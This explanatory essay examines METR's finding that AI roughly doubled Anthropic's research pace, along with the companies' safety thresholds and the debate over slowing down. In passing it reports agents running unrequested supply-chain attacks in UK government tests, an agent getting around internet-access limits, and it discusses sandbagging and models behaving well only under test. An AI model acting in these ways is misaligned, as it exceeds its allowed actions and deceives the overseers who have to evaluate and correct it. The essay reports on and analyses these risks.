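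Some of the newest points on the graph are models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones that Anthropic has finished training: Model 2 (July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). These models raised the estimate somewhat. Anthropic had given a factor of 1.7 in the technical document it published with Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR said its own figure was higher because it had data on newer models, Infobae reports.

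### Looking for other causes

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration, according to Infobae, and stresses how uncertain that is. The percentage applies to the increase in speed, so if Anthropic were improving its models twice as fast as before, it would still be improving them 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's contribution grew later.

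Growth in training compute doesn't seem to explain the steeper line. The earlier slope already reflected years of that growth, so compute could only have made the line steeper by growing faster than before, and METR is confident that it didn't. Anthropic's accounts seem consistent with this. Its spending on training, research and its own use of Claude rose about fivefold in the year to mid-2026, close to the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute across the industry since 2010. So the funding loop seems to have kept compute growing without speeding up that growth much.

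However, METR's confident statement is about training. If Anthropic had more chips for experiments than it would have had under the old trend, that could also have sped up research.

Hiring is harder to dismiss, since two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, by dprkay's count. One called it the biggest factor, and the other ranked it among the two biggest. But hiring has the same problem as compute, since Anthropic was already hiring before October 2025. Dprkay guesses that the number of people working on capabilities multiplies by 1.5 to 2 each year, which is no faster than the two- to threefold growth in total staff at the leading companies in earlier years. Headcount growth could understate the effect of a few exceptional recruits, which nobody has a good way to measure.

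Another interviewee, identified only as researcher L, favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was. It could be a discovery, a change in how teams work, or something else.

A single discovery can greatly speed up AI progress. When developers began training reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, three of the four capability measures that Epoch AI examined sped up, including the ECI. Another Epoch page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the speed-up to April 2024 and estimates that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster afterwards. Agents were doing very little AI research at the time, so the pace has already nearly doubled once without much help from them.

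This makes it hard to infer the cause from the graph alone. The speedup from a discovery can last, as the faster pace that came with reasoning models did for years. METR's other evidence is mostly interviews, surveys and internal records. It describes the interviews and surveys as "consistent with" AI having doubled the pace, which is a modest claim, and much of the remaining evidence is secret.

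### What Anthropic blacked out

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and some of them do. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

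Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the day of publication. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, he accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he says the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR is worried about. He calls this a trade-off that the company is still weighing.

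The second reason is a good one if METR is right. A competitor that learned how Anthropic gets so much research out of its agents could copy the method within weeks. But this only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, and others could check it without publishing it. Mowshowitz, who would have liked fewer redactions, endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Other independent researchers could also review the records under the terms METR had and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

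Until somebody does, the public evidence alone gives good reason to think that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising faster, but much weaker reason to think that AI is the cause.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra (2026) tests METR's attribution in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by working out what it implies about individual researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

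Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If growth in training compute hasn't sped up, the whole acceleration has to come from algorithms. Suppose algorithms used to account for half of progress. For overall progress to become twice as fast, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast, because the half that comes from compute hasn't sped up. If algorithms used to account for two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for some uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI and uses a range of 2 to 3.

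Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that AI increases only the labour. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, the pace of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

The same steps can be reversed, using estimates of researchers' uplift to calculate how fast capabilities improve. The table assumes that algorithms used to account for half of progress.

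| Uplift per researcher | Algorithmic progress | Capabilities overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Greenblatt, spring 2026) | 1.3 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast |
| 2.5 times (Kwa, July 2026) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's poll, March 2026) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 times | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 times (users of the best internal model, October 2026) | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Cotra then corrects for ideas getting harder to find, since faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour to keep up the new pace. She thinks the uplift needed after several months may be around 10 times, though she calls the number very uncertain.

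Cotra's figure means that each researcher gets ten days of thinking, reading and typing done in one day. This differs from having ten times the staff, who would get in each other's way, as Trammell's argument about parallel work suggests. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring, however many people it hired.

Cotra's estimate of 10 is close to the 12 that staff reported in the October polls, and she finds the match surprisingly good. But METR treats those polls as very weak evidence, and her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. She also assumes in her calculation that AI caused the doubling, so the result can't confirm that AI did.

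I find it more useful for showing where people disagree. Anyone who thinks Kwa's 2.5 is still about right for researchers in October has to believe either that capabilities are speeding up by much less than a factor of two or that something other than AI caused most of the speedup. The figure for researchers could have risen from 2.5 to around 10 within a few months, because they had much better models by then. But that is a very large change, and Anthropic said in April that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace.

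### One big step or a steeper line

Anthropic released its first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, and it scored far above the company's earlier models. If that jump came from a single step up to a larger model, a trend line that includes it could exaggerate the change in pace. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 10 points mid-year. Scores then rise by 25 points that year, which looks like a 1.7-fold acceleration even though the pace was the same before and after the step.

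Todd leaned towards this explanation earlier in the year, and thought the jump more likely came from something like a larger model than from AI speeding up research. Anthropic attributed the jump to people but gave no details.

METR replies that a jump alone doesn't fit the data, because the models since then have also improved faster than the old trend. Dprkay tested a compromise by redrawing the graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it, and found that the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Because researchers need time to benefit from a better model, dprkay also tried changing the slope ten weeks after an early form of Mythos Preview, which gave a ratio of 1.69.

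The acceleration also remains when the Mythos models are left out. In dprkay's version without them, the recent line rises by 34.8 points a year, which is steeper than METR's. This may be partly because Anthropic can train its smaller models on Mythos's output, which helps them catch up with it, but they can't keep closing the gap at that rate for long.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
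| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Dprkay, a jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63 |
| Dprkay, the same with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

If Mythos Preview's jump in performance came from Anthropic using far more compute on it, that seems to conflict with METR's confidence about training compute. Dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the long-run compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below it. In that case, the smaller models had lowered the measured trend, and part of the apparent acceleration was a return to the long-run trend.

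Dprkay guesses that the pace is now about twice the old one, but that it was more like 1.5 times for much of 2026. The factors in the table fit that guess, since they rise as newer models are included. The rise could also be noise, because the scores have large error bars and the same few recent models determine every estimate.

### Easy grading and a slow start

Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that a program or another model can grade, which means developers can also train models on such tasks. An index built from benchmarks may therefore rise faster than a model's ability to do messier work, such as deciding whether a disappointing experiment is worth repeating. For this reason, METR limits its headline judgement to well-specified tasks and is less sure about other tasks.

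This limitation matters less for speeding up AI research than for AI's usefulness in general, because much of AI research, such as making training code run faster, is easy to grade. But the work people still do at Anthropic is mostly messy, and if models are improving at that kind of work no faster than before, agents will run out of work they can take over.

The error could go the other way, because METR also saw signs that the AECI has at times understated growth in what the models achieve in practice.

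The baseline may also be too low because, as METR acknowledges, Anthropic may have improved its models unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If a normal pace for the company was 18 points a year rather than 15, the factor falls from 1.9 to 1.6. However, Epoch also found a pace of roughly 15 points a year for the best models from all developers after April 2024, so Anthropic's earlier pace was ordinary if the two indexes use similar scales.

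### The view from outside

The best public models have shown no such doubling. In Epoch's tables, the highest ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024.

Mowshowitz and Peter Wildeford, whom he quotes, attribute the difference to unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its earlier pace. Unreleased models can explain only part of the difference, because Anthropic had arrived at 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that catches up with the leader improves faster than the leader does, so its own trend line gets steeper while the record for the whole industry rises at the same pace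 as before. The two indexes may also weight different benchmarks.

METR's finding would be less alarming if the company's faster progress came from catching up, because it would end once the company matched the leading developers. If agents caused the acceleration, other developers would presumably speed up too, since they use similar agents, and this should appear in the public record within a year or so.

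Revenue shows the opposite effect. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, became a bigger part of the total.

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. If the capability index now rises twice as fast, horizons should double in about half the time, because a steady rise on the index corresponds to a steady doubling time. METR can't check this with its present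 tasks, because it considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, and Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reported METR's next round of tests on public models. It concluded that the skills that matter for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

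METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI's published figures describe how much work its agents do, not how fast its models improve. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, which may show whether the company attributes as much of the change to AI as METR does.

### What forecasters made of it

METR's report persuaded many people to expect powerful AI sooner, according to Mowshowitz. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own mind only slightly, since he had already expected something like this. He estimates that events are several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

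Cotra calls the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. *AI 2027* and most other projections by outside researchers had put superintelligence much later.

The "if" matters because a doubled pace doesn't require feedback strong enough to keep accelerating progress. Suppose outside inputs, such as chips and staff, keep growing as before, and the feedback strength is 0.5. Each point of progress from those inputs then eventually leads to two points in total, so the pace doubles and stays there. A loop of that strength would eventually produce what METR found.

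The economists' calibration gives a similar result. If AI gave Anthropic's researchers no uplift in October 2025 and a tenfold uplift a year later, and the AECI rose by 29 points over that year, the strength of the research loop is about 0.5 when *r* is 1. The strength is about 1.1 when *r* is 2.1, the value that follows from Ho's estimate. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower both numbers.

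A strength of 0.5 is not very reassuring, though, because the pace would settle at four times the original if the strength rose to 0.75, and at ten times if it rose to 0.9. Agents that take over a few more kinds of research could raise the pace a lot even if the loop's strength never reaches 1.

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its finding. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

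One possible limit is the cost of the agents. Dprkay reads OpenAI's graph as showing that the company's researchers at the 90th percentile for agent use doubled that use between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day at customer prices. If the true cost is a tenth of that, each uses about $190,000 of compute in a working year. Three more doublings would bring this to $1.5 million. A rich company might pay that for its best researchers, but at the summer's rate, use would reach that level in less than four months.

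## How faster progress leads to dangerous capabilities, and what developers do about it

Any harm from faster progress would come from the capabilities it produces. METR examined Anthropic's acceleration because AI that greatly speeds up AI development could produce extreme and risky capabilities suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them. Developers will probably produce some of these capabilities without aiming to, because they come with skills that customers pay for.

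### The same skills repair code and attack it

Developers who train agents to be better programmers will probably also make them better hackers, because the two tasks take similar skills. An agent that repairs an online shop's checkout page reads unfamiliar code, guesses where the fault is, tests the guess and tries again. An agent that hacks the shop does much the same, except that it looks for a fault it can exploit.

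In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Software companies can fix such flaws if they hear about them before attackers do, which is a good reason to restrict who can use the model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, only to vetted organisations, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

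Restricting access may not give defenders much time. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download and modify, are on average only about four months behind closed ones, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The lag may be longer for hacking than for other skills, but a hospital or a small firm can easily take four months to install an update.

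Agents can also attack systems that nobody told them to attack. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the agent completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that the victims rely on. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs.

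The institute's percentages reflect both how well a model hacks and how readily it oversteps its task. Astra may be a much better hacker than its predecessor, or it may be only slightly better but less careful about following its instructions. OpenAI's public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so ordinary customers should see less of this behavior, but somebody who stole the model could run it without the filters.

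Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of the main threats in its risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but he thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice. He seems right, since agents broke into several real organisations during tests in 2026.

### Testing takes calendar time

Suppose a developer needs six months to test a model and build safeguards for it. At the old pace, its newest model is by then six months of progress ahead of the one it tested. If the pace doubles, the newest model is ahead by what used to be a year of progress, and the gap on Anthropic's capability index grows from about 7.5 points to 14.5. To keep the gap from growing, the developer would have to finish in three months.

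A developer can speed up some of this work, for example by running automated tests overnight on more chips. But it can't shorten the months of use it takes for customers to find ways around a safeguard, or build a more secure data centre in half the time just because its models are improving twice as fast.

Mistakes also do more harm when progress is faster. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic discovered that the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous requests had a gap involving known chemical and biological weapons, which it had overlooked for eleven months. If progress doubles in speed, models improve as much in eleven months as they previously did in almost two years, so the same oversight would leave much stronger models unprotected by the end.

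Faster progress also makes capability tests obsolete sooner. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August, meaning its models scored too high for the tests to distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. The company still rated this risk "low", but with less conviction than before, as rud.is notes. If progress is twice as fast, a test that would have lasted two years lasts one, which leaves half the time to write its replacement.

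Rodriguez adds that each turn of the research loop leaves less time to check a model before it starts helping to build the next one. If the checks miss a fault in a model's behavior, the model may already have written code or training data for its successor by the time someone finds the fault.

### Models that outsiders can't examine

A developer starts using a new model before selling it, and may never sell it. Outsiders can't test these models unless the developer gives them access. On 5 November, METR published its findings about the models Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier. By the time the findings came out, Anthropic had finished training Model 3 and Model 4, The Indian Express reports. At a doubled pace, that interval contained more than seven months of progress at the old rate.

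In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers its own use of its models more likely than customers' use to lead to a catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's agents can work on the code, data and safeguards of the next Claude, while customers mostly use agents for their own work.

How much an outside reviewer can find out also depends on the developer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its risk report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Their METR colleagues who studied automated research got far more data. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

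### Anthropic's threshold: two years of progress in one

Anthropic has long said which capabilities should lead it to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains the list, and the company made its threshold for automated research more specific in August 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. A single model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or progress across its models could double, under these conditions:

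- **Pace:** Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would make in two at the baseline. It compares the new pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help.
- **Cause:** automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- **Outlook:** if the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

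The policy applies if Anthropic observes such a doubling or expects one. Expectations matter because developers can benchmark a model only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waits until scores from several models confirm a steeper trend may have crossed the threshold many months earlier.

Doubling the pace of progress would require each researcher to get about nine times as much done, not just twice as much, according to a rough calculation that Cotra and others use.

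### Low risk, but perhaps over the line

The August risk report was the first real test of this definition. In it, Anthropic wrote that research had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" and that it hadn't reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

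Those two judgements are compatible because Anthropic designed the threshold as an early warning, to be crossed before the risk is high. Crossing it means that capabilities may soon grow faster than the company's safeguards, which can be true while its current models are still too weak or too well contained to cause a catastrophe.

METR objected mainly to how Anthropic described its own data, and thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration. From figures in the private version, METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97. That is indeed less than 2, but readers of the public version could not tell how close it was.

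A speed-up by a factor of 2 would not have been enough to cross the threshold, because AI also has to be a plausible cause. Anthropic was fairly confident that things other than AI had started the speed-up in 2025, though it believed its models had since become a key factor in keeping it going. According to Zinner, most of the researchers at METR and Anthropic who worked on the question leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July.

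By November some opinions had shifted. Zvi reports that Cotra read her METR colleagues' assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the line. Ord allows for a one-off jump at Mythos and gets a factor of only about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that benchmark scores were the main evidence from METR that Anthropic hadn't redacted, but not METR's main evidence overall.

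The benchmark scores are too imprecise to distinguish between them. METR's interval for October runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. Anthropic would have needed several more models to bring the interval clearly above or below 2, and by then the answer would have been of little use.

### What Anthropic announced in November

Anthropic changed its position within two weeks in its documents for investors. This explains why some news reports described the company as approaching the threshold and others described it as having already crossed it.

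| Date (2026) | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report | Acceleration below a factor of 2, threshold not reached |
| 26 October | Original prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, though no current model had exceeded it |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
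| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

On 10 November, Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The system card doesn't contradict the second amendment, because the card is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading. Neither document means that Claude can now improve itself without people.

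In the first amendment, Anthropic also admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts of acceleration but couldn't publish them.

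Anthropic's safety announcement is open to doubt because it appeared in a prospectus. Two incentives would lead the company to announce the threshold early. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) mentions sceptics who regard a prospectus as partly advertising and think a claim to be near self-improving AI may just be a sales pitch. Lawyers also like to list every conceivable risk so that shareholders can't complain later that they weren't warned. But METR, which had no shares to sell, had independently found a pace about twice the old one a few days before.

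### What happens once the threshold is met

Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to have in place at this point:

- It aims for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour, by staff or by AI systems.
- It would check its models systematically for misalignment, partly by studying their inner workings and partly by trying to provoke bad behaviour.
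- Its own testers should find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to look for them.
- It would do ambitious research on security and describe its progress in risk reports that outsiders review.

Rodriguez thinks this should include security good enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". By 10 November, Anthropic had said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

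These plans would make it easier to see what agents are doing and harder to steal them, which is valuable, but none requires the company to slow its research. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. The company dropped that promise in February 2026.

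Anthropic is also considering a rule that would keep people in control of how it develops its most advanced models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design new models safely without meaningful human oversight. The rule would limit how independent the agents are, but not how much they speed up the people supervising them. METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace mostly with people still in charge.

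### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement are further apart. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security.

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks. If a model reaches this level, the company must halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

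OpenAI's Critical threshold therefore requires progress to be five times as fast, while Anthropic's requires it to be twice as fast, so a company that had doubled its pace with AI could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's. OpenAI also requires the faster pace to be sustained, which delays the warning. If it waited four months to be sure, it would make 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI's other criterion, a "superhuman research scientist", could apply sooner but is much harder to measure.

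A Critical rating doesn't necessarily keep a model off the market either. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, limiting its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. That may have been reasonable, but it shows that a company can respond to its highest risk rating by restricting access. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the levels may change.

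### Safety research speeds up too

Many people at AI companies would reply that the same agents also do safety research. If agents double the pace of both capabilities and safety research, each new model will arrive in half the time but get as much safety work as before. One encouraging example is an Anthropic experiment in which agents did far better than two human researchers on the safety problem of using weak models to supervise strong ones.

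People had given the agents in that experiment a score to maximise, which makes research easy to automate. Safety researchers usually don't have such a score. For example, they can't measure whether a model would deceive its users just by counting how often it admits to deceiving them. So the experiment doesn't show that agents can already do most safety research.

The speed-up in testing is limited for the same reason as the speed-up in coding. Suppose agents can do half of the work in a six-month test programme ten times as fast. The programme then takes 3.3 months. If AI progress doubles in pace, the frontier moves as far in that time as it used to in 6.6 months, so safety work nearly keeps up. If progress triples, the frontier moves by 9.9 months at the old rate, and even if the agents did their half instantly, that would only fall to nine months. To keep up, developers would have to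 shorten the other half of the programme too.

Developers also need agents they can trust. In its August report, Anthropic discusses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. A misaligned model might do this in safety research but not in capability research, and nobody would notice any single piece of bad work. Anthropic thinks it would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by such sandbagging in the cases of misalignment it considers most relevant. But it concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, in which case they might behave well only during tests.

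Anthropic already relies on AI for some of this checking. Automated monitors examine how its staff's agents behave, and Claude reviewed the company's assessment of the risk that Claude is misaligned. Such a review takes little effort to request, and this one may well have caught errors. But if Claude were hiding something, its own review would be unlikely to reveal it.

Agents will probably speed up safety research a great deal, though some parts of it more than others. A company could compensate by giving safety work a larger share of its agents and chips, but that would leave fewer for improving the next model.

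### Whether developers can slow down

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a more direct solution, writing that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of A.I. models". He argued that progress would still seem fast, and that people should use the extra time well. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate globally. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express.

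Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This helps outsiders see the acceleration but doesn't reduce it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making clear that the company won't slow down on its own and that the rest of Amodei's plan has to apply to the whole industry.

OpenAI did stop some of its work, but because of incidents rather than speed. After its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that OpenAI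 also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its instructions.

A two-week pause is very short. Even at double the old pace, it delays only what used to be a month of progress, and researchers can use the time to plan a better training run. The September pause went further because it covered tool use. Agents need tools to run experiments, so OpenAI interrupted its AI-assisted research, at least the part that used its best models. These pauses are good evidence that a large developer can stop quickly when it wants to, but weaker evidence that it would stop for long, since OpenAI intended to resume once it had better safeguards.

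A law could apply to competitors as well. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has proposed a cap on self-improving AI, but it is hard to decide what any such cap should measure. If lawmakers capped only AI that designs its successor without people, a company could legally double its pace, as Anthropic did. If they capped the pace itself, a regulator would have to measure it more precisely than METR could in eleven weeks with Anthropic's help.

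### Why Anthropic doesn't want to slow down alone

Anthropic describes its business plan as "closing the loop", in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. According to Mowshowitz, it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the company also warns investors that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

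According to the same article, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, which explains much of the pressure to release new models. If the company released nothing for six months, it would have to rely on models of an age that now brings in less than a fifth of its revenue, while still making its chip payments on schedule.

But customers buy the newest model partly because it is available. If no developer released anything for six months, most customers would presumably keep using the models they had. A company would therefore lose much less if all developers paused than if it paused alone. This makes it reasonable for Anthropic to prefer a joint slowdown, though it also lets every company wait for the others.

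Shareholders probably can't force Anthropic to speed up. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company chooses most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its public purpose against profit. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the founders acknowledged in a letter to investors that safe development may require slowing the growth of capabilities, especially when AI itself is speeding up that growth. So Anthropic's leaders could slow down if they decided that reducing the risk was worth losing business.

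### The case against slowing

When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, its main argument against pausing alone was that this would make the world more dangerous. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would determine how fast AI advances. The careful developer would also lose the money and advanced models it needs for safety research, and its influence on governments and competitors.

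Other opponents think no general slowdown is needed. Mark Zuckerberg pointed out in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reports. Developers can hold back the models that worry them and keep improving the rest. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Optimists about self-improving AI expect it to make people far more productive and to speed up scientific discovery, so they think any delay would postpone cures and inventions.

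Zuckerberg's approach works if developers can tell which models are dangerous, which becomes harder when tests saturate and models arrive faster than anyone can examine them. Slowing down would mean losing future benefits, but a slowdown from twice the 2024 pace to the 2024 pace would still leave AI improving at a rate few people considered slow at the time.

The argument about careless competitors is harder to answer, because it also applies to a slowdown that only some countries or companies join. If the leading developers halved their pace while open models, four months behind, kept improving at the leaders' former rate, the open models would catch up in eight months. They might take longer, since their developers learn from the leaders' products, which would be improving more slowly. But a slowdown that leaves out open models could give people only limited extra time before anyone can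 download a model as strong as the leaders' own.

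## Whether improving agents sooner leaves less time to prepare

If developers slowed all AI progress, people would have longer to prepare for dangerous models. It is less clear that neglecting only agents would have the same effect, because somebody would eventually notice how much better agents could be. The improvements might then come quickly, when the underlying models were already much stronger.

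Paul Christiano made this argument in his 2023 post on sharing information about language model capabilities. He accepted that better agents draw investment into AI and so reduce the time available to react. But he thought the time lost might be worth no more than the time gained later. He tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance.

### Using up the easy improvements early

In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. Christiano considered what would happen if they were investing only millions in agents and agents mattered a lot for overall performance. A small further investment could then make AI much more capable. This is an *overhang*, capability that developers can gain easily because they have neglected an area. The longer they neglect it, the stronger the models will be when they do invest in it.

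Work on agents in 2023 would use up some of the easy improvements while models were still weak. Fewer would be left for later investors to fund, so later progress would be slower than otherwise.

Christiano illustrated this by imagining that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. He thought this would have lowered the risk, because the next step up in spending would have been prohibitively hard. But he expected that speeding up AI progress in general in 2023 would do harm on balance, partly because society had begun to invest heavily in understanding AI and adapting to it. He considered agents an unusually favourable case because they were neglected and, he thought, safer than other AI systems of equal ability.

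Christiano based his reasons for thinking them safer on agents like AutoGPT. Such an agent works one step at a time, taking steps a person would probably approve of, given the goal. Nobody has to turn the goal into a score, so the agent is less likely to engage in *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A good scaffold also gets more out of a weaker model, and he thought weaker models were less likely to deceive the people training them. People can also read the steps and intervene.

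### One day now for half a day later

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day. Suppose that models would normally reach a middling level on 2 May and a dangerous level a year after that. With extra work on agents, they reach the middling level on 1 May. Progress then slows a little because the easiest improvements are gone, and models reach the dangerous level only half a day early. People have one day less to prepare before models reach the middling level, but half a day more between that level and the dangerous one, when models are stronger.

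He also guessed that a later day would be worth about twice as much as a day when he was writing. He expected far more technical work on the risks once AI is very powerful, including studies of failures in systems similar to the dangerous ones. Governments react mostly to what AI can already do. For policy, he thought one extra day in 2023 was worth much more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

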